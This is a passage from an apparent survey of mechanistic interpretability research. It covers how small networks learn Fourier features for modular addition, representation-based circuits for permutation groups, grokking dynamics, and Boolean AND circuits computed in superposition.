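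In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, using neurons that raise their input to the kth power. The best neurons again have one frequency each, but the proof requires 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, which quadruples with each additional number and comes to 2,944 for four numbers modulo 47. They trained a network of that width on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs, and it learned single-frequency neurons spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies.

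They also observed weaker grokking with more numbers, which they attributed to the task's greater complexity. But they lowered the modulus from 97 to 5 as they went from two numbers to five, so the number of inputs may not be the cause.

### Competition between frequencies

He and colleagues studied how training reaches the best networks, which the margin theorem describes. They started with very small weights, so the network at first gives all p answers nearly the same probability. At this stage, lowering the loss is approximately the same as raising the average margin, and each neuron's gradient depends only on its own weights. Within a neuron, each frequency also evolves separately.

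For one frequency in one neuron, let α and φ be the amplitude and phase of the input weights, which are the same for both numbers here. Let β and ψ be the amplitude and phase of the output weights, and let D = 2φ − ψ be the phase mismatch. Approximately,

dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dφ/dt = −2pβ sin D

dψ/dt = p(α²/β) sin D

The last two equations turn the phases until ψ = 2φ, the relation that He and colleagues found in trained networks. The first two equations make a frequency's amplitudes grow faster the larger they already are and the closer ψ is to 2φ. If ψ and 2φ differ by more than 90 degrees, the cosine is negative, and the amplitudes shrink until the difference falls below 90 degrees.

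Small initial differences therefore become large. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron start with α = β and the same amplitude, but one is perfectly matched and the other is off by 60 degrees. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only about ninefold.

He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably comes to dominate. When the amplitudes differ, a frequency with a larger amplitude can dominate despite a larger mismatch. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. It also explains why different neurons settle on different frequencies.

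The derivation assumes squaring neurons, but He and colleagues found that, in practice, a few well-matched squaring neurons outgrew the rest and made training unstable. ReLU neurons trained reliably but follow the theory only approximately. A ReLU neuron that starts with one frequency also picks up small components at multiples of that frequency, and their strengths fall off roughly as the inverse square of the multiple.

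### Deriving the basis from the data

These equations describe sines and cosines because He and colleagues wrote the weights as sums of these functions from the start. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives that basis from statistics of the training data.

For small weights, the main terms of the gradient contain conditional probabilities, such as the probability of answer z given the first input x. On the complete addition table, this probability is 1/p for every z, because x alone gives no information about the sum. The first useful statistic is the joint probability of the second input y and the answer z, given x. As a matrix, it has 1/p wherever z = y + x and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by this matrix shifts its entries by x places and divides them by p.

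Shifts give the same result in any order, and as a consequence they share a full set of eigenvectors, which are vectors that a matrix only rescales. An eigenvector q of the shift by one place satisfies

q(y + 1) = ω q(y)

so q(y) is proportional to ωʸ. Because the numbers wrap around after p steps, ωᵖ must equal 1. The solutions are the p characters, the waves of the Fourier expansion modulo p. All p values of ω are different, so these eigenvectors are unique up to scale. The addition table therefore determines the basis in which the early training equations separate.

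The same reasoning explains why networks that multiply have dense additive spectra. For multiplication, the matrix for x takes y to xy. On the non-zero numbers, the shared eigenvectors of these matrices are waves over exponents rather than waves over the numbers. For bitwise exclusive-or, the shared eigenvectors are the parities. Wang and colleagues also applied their method to exclusive-or and found the predicted frequencies in trained networks.

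Their equations include weight decay, which acts as a threshold, so only frequencies that grow quickly enough survive. Without it, each frequency would grow without limit after a time that depends on its starting weights. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on 80% of the addition table, with random answers for a tenth of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network memorised every training pair and got every new pair wrong. With a decay of 0.0001, it fitted the random answers but generalised almost perfectly. At 0.0005 it generalised and ignored the random answers, and at 0.001 training failed to converge.

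Most neurons shrank towards zero during training, and the few that grew had sparse spectra. The growth of the 100 sparsest neurons came mainly from the correctly labelled pairs.

### The stages of grokking

When part of the table is missing, a network can lower its training loss by memorising. He et al. trained on 75% of the table modulo 23 with strong weight decay and distinguished three stages.

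During the first stage, the network memorises the training pairs. All the frequencies in a neuron grow, at different speeds, and a dominant one begins to stand out from the noise. Test accuracy reaches about 70% only because the network treats its two inputs identically, so it gets (b, a) right once it has memorised (a, b). It gets every test pair wrong if the swapped pair is also missing from the training set.

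In the second stage, lowering the loss still increases the weights overall, while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each neuron, and test loss drops sharply. The third stage begins at about step 10,000, when the training loss is close to zero and weight decay dominates. The weights then shrink and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

Nanda and colleagues had divided their transformer's training differently, using their ablations of the logits. They computed the restricted loss with only the final model's five frequencies kept, and the excluded loss on the training pairs with those five removed. They reasoned that a memorised solution is spread over all frequencies, so removing five does little damage to it.

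| Passes over the training data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400: memorisation | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The training loss was also flat in the middle phase, even though the network was replacing one way of fitting the training pairs with another. The sum of its squared weights fell during this phase, which suggests that weight decay drove the change. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation.

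In both accounts, weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution, but the middle of training differs. The weights in He's network grew while the test loss fell, whereas those in Nanda's shrank for thousands of passes before the test loss changed. The order of events may depend on the set-up, since the experiments used different architectures and very different shares of the table, 75% and 30%.

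### Features that change while the loss is flat

The restricted and excluded losses use only a network's outputs, but Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tracked the hidden layer through a long plateau in the training loss. They averaged each neuron's activation over all input pairs with the same sum, then subtracted the neuron's overall mean. The Fourier fraction is the variance of these centered averages, summed over the neurons and divided by the neurons' total variance.

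The fraction is 1 when every neuron depends only on a + b. The largest-margin network scores only 0.4, because squaring also produces terms in a − b, 2a and 2b. Despite its name, the measure doesn't test for sparsity. A neuron that responds to only one value of the sum would score 1, even though its spectrum contains every frequency in equal amounts.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks of 512 ReLU neurons on 80% of the table modulo 31, each with new starting weights and a new training set. Before training these networks, they had chosen the settings on earlier runs and decided to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. Throughout that period, every network classified all its training pairs correctly, and its training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by less than 8%. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.115, and accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.

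At intervals, they also fitted new output weights to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. These weights reached 90% accuracy on new pairs by update 6,500 in every run, while the networks' own output weights took until at least update 9,631. The hidden layer could therefore support correct answers on new pairs well before the network gave them.

The flat loss depended on the training method, which normalises the updates so that their length doesn't shrink with the gradient. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan changed the hidden-layer update in deeper networks to a simpler normalised gradient, the networks still generalised, but their loss kept falling during generalisation. They also proved, but only for specially constructed starting weights, that the Fourier fraction can rise during a plateau. One of the two theorems requires at least 515,302 neurons for p = 101.

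### Other learning rules

If periodic weights were a by-product of one optimizer, other training methods should produce different kinds of weights. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared learning rules on networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons, trained on 60% of the addition table modulo 31. A learning rule here combines a method for computing each weight's learning signal with an optimizer that turns these signals into updates. They tried Adam, the usual choice, and eight other optimizers. They also tried deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the outputs towards the right answers and supplies the learning signal.

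Sager and colleagues found that all the rules that produced grokking led to the same periodic computation. They checked the frequencies of the input weights, fitted trigonometric functions to the logits and compared results across random seeds. Some other rules memorised the training pairs but never generalised, and the researchers left those out of the comparison. None of the rules they tested produced a different general method of addition.

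The number of neurons involved did vary. If aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weight vector, the effective number of neurons is (Σ aⱼ)²/Σ aⱼ². The effective number was about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer with Adam, and about 235 with deep feedback control.

Sager and colleagues traced this difference to the size of each neuron's gradient. Weight decay shrinks neurons with small gradients until they are almost unused. When they rescaled every neuron's gradient to the same size, the effective number of neurons rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The periodic computation stayed the same. Networks that spread it over more neurons withstood random deletions better, but those that concentrated it in fewer later learned subtraction about twice as fast. Describing the networks only by their frequencies would miss these differences.

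### Limits of the explanation

For modular addition, these studies explain what causes the Fourier components. The structure of the data determines the basis, and training dynamics favour one frequency per neuron. But the proofs cover only a simplified case.

The margin theorem and the equations for competing frequencies assume training on the complete addition table, which leaves no unseen examples to separate generalising from memorising. Wang and colleagues bound the error from training on a random part of the table, but only while the weights are small. The account of the later stages of grokking rests mainly on experiments.

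Small weights also allow neurons to evolve independently. Once the network's answers become confident, each neuron's gradient depends on all the others. The proofs by He and colleagues cover only an initial period, in which the weights grow by at most a constant factor. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan started with large first-layer weights and still saw the Fourier fraction rise, but that measure can't show whether individual neurons had settled on single frequencies.

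The theory also applies mainly to networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number, so it doesn't explain why Nanda's transformer learned only a few frequencies.

The derivation of the basis depends on addition being commutative, which lets shifts be applied in any order. For permutations, the corresponding matrices don't commute, so they have no complete set of shared eigenvectors, and irreducible representations replace single frequencies. For data without group structure, the matrices may have nothing useful in common, in which case the argument gives no reason to expect a Fourier basis.

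## Controlled experiments on permutation groups

Two research teams trained the same small network to multiply permutations and found the same few irreducible representations in its weights, but they described two different algorithms.

Both teams worked mainly with S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five items. Each permutation can be pictured as moving the items among five numbered places. The product ab means applying b first, then a. The network has a separate embedding for each of its two inputs, a hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons, and a logit for each of the 120 possible answers. It trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and shows grokking.

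### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with an irreducible representation ρ in three steps:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. The output weights hold ρ(c⁻¹) for each candidate c, and the logit for c is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which equals the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹).

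The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when c = ab. If ρ is faithful, meaning that it gives every permutation a different matrix, the right answer is the only candidate that reaches this maximum. For addition modulo p, the matrices are 2 × 2 rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition is a special case of this one.

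The most important representation here comes from the 5 × 5 permutation matrices, which have a 1 in row i and column j when the permutation moves the item in place j to place i. All of them leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Splitting off that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices, which form the standard representation. The trace of each matrix is the number of items its permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The logit for c is therefore the number of items that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1. This logit is 4 for the right answer, 2 for an answer that differs from it by one swap, and −1 for an answer that agrees with it on no item.

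Chughtai and colleagues gave four lines of evidence, with these results for one network:

1. **Logits.** The logits had a correlation of 0.77 with the trace of the standard representation, 0.51 with that of the sign, and zero with the rest. These two functions explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only them reduced the test loss by 70%.
2. **Embeddings.** The embedding matrices could have had rank 120 but had rank 17, which is 16 for the entries of the standard representation and 1 for the sign. The same two representations explained about 94% of the variance in the output weights.
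3. **Neurons.** The standard representation accounted for 119 neurons and the sign for 7, while the other 2 never fired. A linear map recovered the matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.
4. **Ablations.** Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the hidden layer raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of uniform guessing. Removing the parts that depend on a alone or b alone made no difference.

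The second step, matrix multiplication, was the weak point. Chughtai and colleagues worked out how ReLU neurons multiply 1 × 1 matrices, but not how they would multiply 4 × 4 ones. The entries of ρ(ab) also accounted for only 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons. Most of the rest depended on just one of the two inputs.

### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and looked at each neuron's input before the ReLU. This input is the sum of a left value, which depends on a, and a right value, which depends on b. For almost every neuron, both values were practically constant on the cosets of some subgroup.

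The simplest case is a neuron that helps determine whether ab is even or odd. Its left value is the sign of a and its right value is minus the sign of b.

| a | b | Sum of the two values | Output after the ReLU | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | 0 | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | 2 | 2 | Odd |
| Odd | Even | −2 | 0 | Odd |

The neuron fires only when the product ab is odd, but it is silent in one of the two odd cases and in both even cases. A companion neuron with both signs reversed fires in the other odd case, so one of the two fires exactly when ab is odd. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

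Sign neurons can't distinguish between the 60 permutations of each sign, so the network also needs other subgroups. Let H₁ be the subgroup of permutations that leave the item in place 1 where it is, and H₅ the corresponding subgroup for place 5. A neuron for this pair of subgroups checks whether ab moves the item in place 5 to place 1.

| Place j | Left value if a moves the item in place j to place 1 | Right value if b moves the item in place 5 to place j |
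|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose b moves the item from place 5 to place 2, and a moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1. The values −2 and 2 cancel, and ab moves the item from place 5 to place 1. The values cancel only when b moves the item to the place that a moves to place 1. If b moves it to place 4 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4, so the neuron fires, and the item ends up somewhere other than place 1.

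As with the sign, the ReLU loses half the information. If b moves the item to place 2 but a fills place 1 from place 4, the sum is −4 and the neuron outputs zero even though the places differ. A second neuron with reversed signs fires in these cases. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of places, and their answers identify the permutation. When a neuron fires, the output weights lower the logits of the candidates it rules out.

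To test how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues added up the variance of a neuron's values inside each coset of a subgroup H and divided the sum by the neuron's total variance. The result is 0 if the values are constant on every coset. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆, the permutations of six items, has 1,455, so the researchers could try them all and keep the best match. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. More than 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1, and the vast majority of those were below 10⁻⁶.

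They then removed every neuron that scored 1 or more. Of the 128 networks for S₅, 126 lost no accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. The neurons that follow cosets are therefore sufficient for the task, but these results don't show that the network combines them in the proposed way.

### Two accounts of one spectrum

A neuron that follows cosets can have a concentrated spectrum without computing with matrices. The right values in the table above depend only on where b moves the item in place 5. Such functions form a five-dimensional space, with one free value for each place. One dimension consists of the constant functions, and the other four come from the standard representation. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 average to zero, so they have no constant component and their whole spectrum lies on the standard representation. The same holds for the left values.

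The logits don't distinguish between the two accounts either. The number of cosets that ab and c share, over all 25 pairs of places, is the number of items that both permutations move to the same place. This number equals the trace of the standard representation plus 1.

Even the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues recovered from the hidden layer are compatible with a computation that uses cosets. If the layer encodes whether ab moves the item in place j to place i, for all i and j, it encodes the permutation matrix of ab. A change of coordinates then gives the standard representation, whether or not any neurons multiplied two matrices. Ablating that representation also removes the coset information.

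*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) gives another example of this overlap, in S₅ networks with some representations ablated. If only the constant and the sign remain, a network can determine which coset of the even permutations contains ab, but not which of the 60 elements in that coset is correct. Its accuracy over all pairs should therefore be 1/60. Ablating the sign as well should reduce it to 1/120. The exact number of correct answers on held-out pairs depends on how the table is split, and every run on four new random splits matched the predicted number. Both accounts lead to this prediction because it depends only on which permutations the remaining representations can distinguish.

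Individual neurons provide better evidence. A general combination of the entries of ρ(g) can take a different value on each of the 120 permutations, so the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect neurons to be constant on cosets. The output weights also support an explanation based on cosets. Stander and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.81 between the output weights of neurons for the same coset. For neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate, meaning that relabelling the places turns one into the other, the correlation was about zero, although such neurons often share a representation.

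But cosets don't fully explain the spectrum. For some large subgroups, such as H₁, a function that is constant on the cosets has to lie on a single representation, apart from its average. For most smaller subgroups, it doesn't have to. For example, the function that marks membership of the ten-element symmetry group of a pentagon divides its weight mainly between two five-dimensional representations. Trained neurons that followed this subgroup's cosets nevertheless concentrated on one of the two, and which one varied from run to run. Stander and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that margin maximisation might be responsible.

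### Interventions and a control

The coset account predicts how certain changes should affect a trained network. Swapping the left and right embeddings should ruin its performance, because they record different kinds of cosets. Reversing the signs of both should do no harm, because values that cancelled before still cancel, but reversing only one should ruin performance. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then fire whenever ab lies outside its coset. Stander and colleagues confirmed all these predictions.

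In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, these networks can't use exact cosets, although the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues would still apply. The table gives averages over 128 runs for each group.

| Change | S₅: accuracy and loss | Addition modulo 53: accuracy and loss |
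|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99%, 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55%, 0.0711 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1%, 4.76 | 3.85%, 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100%, 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69%, 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0%, 22.39 | 0%, 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100%, 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88%, 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88%, 0.029 | 49.80%, 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98%, 0.0021 | 83.17%, 0.780 |

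Wu and colleagues trained for fewer steps, which explains their higher starting loss, but every change had an effect in the same direction. In both kinds of network, as in the one trained modulo 23, only the |x|/2 part of the ReLU remains when the neurons' contributions are added up. Switching to |x| therefore roughly doubles the useful signal, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate. This improvement is not specific to the coset account, although it had looked like the most distinctive prediction because nothing in the matrix algorithm suggests it. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results do little to support it over other algorithms.

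### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues proposed a third description, based on what they call ρ-sets. A ρ-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices ρ(g) permute among themselves. For example, the four corners of a tetrahedron form a ρ-set for a three-dimensional representation of S₄. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest useful ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each place.

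In this description, each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors u and v from the ρ-set, and all neurons of one circuit share another vector r. Up to scale, the neuron's left value is uᵀρ(a)r, its right value is −rᵀρ(b)v, and its output weight for candidate c is −uᵀρ(c)v. Adding up all pairs gives

score(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(c)v · ReLU( uᵀρ(a)r − rᵀρ(b)v ), with u and v each running over the ρ-set

As u runs over the set, ρ(a⁻¹)u runs over the same vectors in another order, and the same is true of v and ρ(b)v. Relabelling the vectors in this way turns the score into

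score(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v · ReLU( rᵀ(u − v) )

The score therefore depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c = ab. Wu and colleagues proved that, for the standard representation, the score is largest at the identity for every r.

The H₁ and H₅ neuron is an instance of this formula. If u is the vector for place 1, v is the vector for place 5, and r has inner products 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 with the five vectors, the formula reproduces the left and right values in the earlier table. Write r(j) for the inner product at place j, and c(j) for the place to which c moves the item in place j. For the standard representation, the score then becomes

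score(c) = constant − Σⱼ max(0, r(a⁻¹(c(j))) − r(b(j))), with j running from 1 to 5

If c = ab, then a⁻¹(c(j)) = b(j), and every term in the sum is zero. For a wrong answer, at least one term is positive, provided the five values of r differ. For example, if a and b are both the identity, a candidate that swaps places 1 and 2 gets a penalty of 2, while one that swaps places 1 and 5 gets a penalty of 8. The trace would give both candidates the same score, because each agrees with the right answer on three items. This circuit can therefore find the right answer without computing a matrix product or a trace.

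The formula specifies what values a neuron takes on its cosets, how a shared r relates those values across 25 neurons, and what the neurons' output weights are, all of which the coset account left open. It is also consistent with both earlier findings, because Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's values have the form uᵀρ(g)r, with u from a suitable ρ-set, if and only if they are constant on cosets and lie on a single representation.

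ρ-sets may also explain which representations networks learn most often. Multiplying the standard representation by the sign gives another four-dimensional representation, which performs better at the same total weight, so Chughtai and colleagues were surprised that networks learned the standard one more often. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. For the six-dimensional representation, the smallest set has 20 vectors and a complete circuit needs 400 neurons, which is more than the network has, and none of 50 networks learned this representation.

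### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues used each of them to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A program receives the weights and an explanation, such as a list that assigns each neuron to its cosets or ρ-set vectors. It then takes four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower limit on the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one in the idealised network.
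3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds that difference. The real network must answer those pairs correctly.

A false explanation can produce only a weak guarantee, not a false one, because step 3 measures the distance to the real weights. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy, so a proof is informative only if it takes less work than that. With ρ-sets, the idealised network's score depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the margin is the same for every pair and can be found with one run of the network. The complete proof took 0.75 seconds on average, while checking every pair took 2.20 seconds.

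On one example network, the ρ-set explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 100%, while the coset explanation guaranteed only at least 0%, which holds for any network. The idealised coset network had a positive margin, but its possible difference from the real network was larger than this margin on every pair.

The bound was so weak because the coset explanation leaves many weights unspecified. Many assignments of values to cosets make the right pairs cancel, but some of them also produce sums near zero for pairs that should make the neuron fire. The explanation requires the output weights to be smaller on the neuron's coset than elsewhere, but doesn't specify how much smaller. It also omits the output bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each logit, and this bias is large in practice. The program has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Wu and colleagues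 also trained networks without a bias, but the coset bound was still empty in every experiment.

The ρ-set explanation did much better, but not on every network. Of 100 networks trained on S₅, 45 had a guaranteed accuracy of at least 95%. Most of the others had a bound of zero, and the average bound across all 100 was 50.4%. Another 45 networks did not fit the explanation, either because r varied between neurons or because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The average bound for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. The share of networks that did not fit was similar for S₄, at 48%, but higher for the even permutations of five items, at 78%.

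These proofs are strong evidence for the ρ-set explanation in the networks where they succeed. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because someone has to translate an informal explanation into a program, and a better translation might give a better bound. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions for cosets may have been unnecessarily severe. An empty bound therefore shows only that they couldn't derive the network's accuracy from the coset account, which could still be true.

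The failed proofs also exposed a difference that measurements of individual neurons had missed. All 100 networks had neurons that were constant on cosets and concentrated on single representations, but nearly half of the networks combined their neurons in some way that nobody had yet explained.

### A theorem for all finite groups

The experiments did not explain why each neuron learns a single representation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explained this for a simplified network by extending their analysis of modular addition to every finite group.

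Each neuron in their network squares its input. Its left, right and output weights are three functions on the group, with Fourier coefficients that are matrices A, B and C for each irreducible representation. When the logits are small, training approximately increases the quantity

Σ d · Tr(C\*BA), with the sum running over all irreducible representations except the constant

where d is the size of the matrices and the star means the conjugate transpose. For addition modulo p, each matrix is a single number, and this becomes the sum of products of three coefficients that appeared in the margin proof of Morwani and colleagues. There, a neuron did best by concentrating on one frequency. Here it also has to decide how to distribute its weight within a matrix.

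He and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to one non-constant representation, together with its complex conjugate if the two differ. The surviving matrices A, B and C all have rank one, and C is a positive multiple of BA. This relation generalises the rule for modular addition that a neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases. Training could also converge to other solutions, but these are either unstable or reachable only if the starting weights satisfy exact equalities, which random weights almost never do.

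A rank-one matrix is a column vector times a row vector. Each of the neuron's weight functions therefore has the form xᵀρ(g)y for some vectors x and y, or the real part of this expression when the representation is complex. Wu and colleagues had already observed rank-one coefficients and the relation between A, B and C in trained ReLU networks. He and colleagues tested the theorem on a non-commutative group of 21 elements with three-dimensional representations. The second-largest singular value of the coefficient matrices fell towards zero relative to the largest, as expected for rank-one matrices, and the network reached perfect accuracy.

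This favours the claim by Chughtai and colleagues that irreducible representations are the units that training selects. The theorem predicts that each neuron uses a single representation, even where cosets would allow a mixture, as with the pentagon subgroup. But it doesn't support their account of the computation, in which neurons multiply full matrices. A rank-one neuron uses one number from ρ(a) and one from ρ(b). Many neurons can jointly contain the matrix ρ(ab), but the ρ-set circuit shows that they can do so by comparing such numbers, without a separate matrix multiplication step.

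The theorem also doesn't predict that neurons follow cosets. A function xᵀρ(g)y is constant on the left cosets of a subgroup H if every element of H leaves y unchanged. Each vector in the five-element ρ-set is left unchanged by 24 of the 120 permutations, which form such a subgroup. Only the identity leaves a typical y unchanged, and the function can then take 120 different values. The theorem allows any directions for x and y, so the ReLU networks' tendency to learn special directions remains an empirical finding.

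The theorem relies on several assumptions that don't hold for those networks: training on the complete multiplication table, weight vectors of fixed length, and an approximate loss. The approximation stays close to the real training path only for a limited time, which depends on how small the logits are. For non-commutative groups, the theorem describes each neuron separately and doesn't prove that the neurons together give the right answers.

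The choice of representation may also depend on the training method. The squaring networks learned higher-dimensional representations more often, because random initialization gives these representations more of the starting weight. The ReLU networks, which were also trained with weight decay and on an incomplete table, more often learned representations with small ρ-sets. He and colleagues leave open how representations are distributed among neurons for non-commutative groups, so their theorem does not predict which circuits a trained network will contain.

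## Controlled experiments on Boolean circuits

Logical formulas are harder to study with Fourier analysis than addition is, because even a single AND of many bits has a long Fourier expansion. Researchers have used other methods to explain several networks that compute such formulas. They examined the signs of weights and identified logic gates or short programs that match the networks' internal values. Comparing these explanations with the Fourier spectrum shows what a Fourier analysis would have missed.

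### Many ANDs in few neurons

With bits written as 0 or 1, a neuron can compute the AND of two bits as ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1). Doing this for every pair among 10,000 bits would take about 50 million neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that far fewer are enough if only a few bits equal 1 at the same time. Computation in superposition means that a layer computes more features than it has neurons. Their construction has three steps:

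1. For each neuron, give every input a weight of 1 with a small probability p, and a weight of 0 otherwise.
2. Set every neuron's bias to −1, so that it fires only when at least two of its inputs are on.
3. To read the AND of two particular inputs, average the outputs of all neurons that have weight 1 for both.

When only the two inputs are on, each of these neurons outputs exactly 1. Other active inputs can raise the reading but never lower it. The table gives the average reading for p = 0.05 when exactly three inputs are on.

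| Inputs of the pair that are on | Correct AND | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.05 |
| One | 0 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.007 |

When one input of the pair is on, a neuron fires wrongly only if it also has weight 1 for another active input, and the probability of this is p for each such input. When neither is on, the neuron fires wrongly only if it has weight 1 for at least two other active inputs, so the error is of order p². With 40,000 neurons, the reading for each pair averages over about 100 neurons, so most readings are close to these values.

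The errors grow with the number of active inputs. With 21 inputs on, the readout for a pair that includes only one of them would average 1, the same as for a true AND when no other inputs are on. The construction therefore works only when the inputs are sparse.

For a fixed number of active inputs and a permitted error ε, Hänni and colleagues proved that a width of order (log m)⁸/ε² is enough for all pairs of m inputs. This grows far more slowly than m², but Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Hänni and colleagues also extended the construction to deep circuits by adding layers that correct errors before they accumulate.

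The usual Fourier spectrum would miss the ANDs entirely. If N is the number of active inputs that a neuron reads, its output is

ReLU(N − 1) = N − 1 + [N = 0]

where the bracket equals 1 if N is zero, and 0 otherwise. Everything except the bracket is linear in the input bits. In the example with 10,000 bits, a neuron reads about 500 of them, and under uniformly random inputs all 500 are off with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. Its Fourier coefficient on any pair of those bits is equally small. The spectrum would make the layer look linear, because a typical uniform input has 5,000 active bits and the construction works only for a handful.

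### The circuits that training finds

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the same task, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. They learned a different circuit, in which every neuron reads every input. Each neuron's weights took only two values, roughly 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs are:

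| Active bits | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, and averaging over many neurons reduces it. Training produced this shared circuit even when there were enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own neuron. With ten or more active inputs, training began to produce worse solutions, such as 0.4 times the sum of the two bits.

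This readout adds the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. Hänni and colleagues proved that a readout of this form recovers every AND from a sufficiently wide layer of random, untrained weights. Finding an AND in a hidden layer with a fitted readout is therefore not evidence that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues suggest that their result could explain why researchers can read the exclusive-or of unrelated concepts from language models. Exclusive-or is a parity, so the same caution applies to Fourier components.

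A low loss can also be misleading. One earlier toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the network's advantage in loss to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets, and the advantage vanished without that mixing. Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up in which the choice of loss function determined the solution. The network computed half the functions and dropped the rest when trained with squared error, but computed all of them approximately, using five to seven shared neurons for each, when trained with the fourth power of the error.

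### Reading a formula from the signs of the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for shared neurons in networks that learn a whole formula. One network had 16 inputs, 16 ReLU neurons and one output. It learned an OR of eight ANDs, with each input in exactly one AND. They described the work in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* and later presented it at the ICLR conference as *Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability*.

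Adler and colleagues explain the network by what they call feature channel coding. Each AND has a code, a set of neurons where both of its inputs have positive weights. Neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15 formed the code for b₃ AND b₁₁, and neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14 formed the code for b₉ AND b₁₃. These neurons have negative biases, so they respond weakly to one active input and strongly to two. The output neuron gives them positive weights and acts as the OR.

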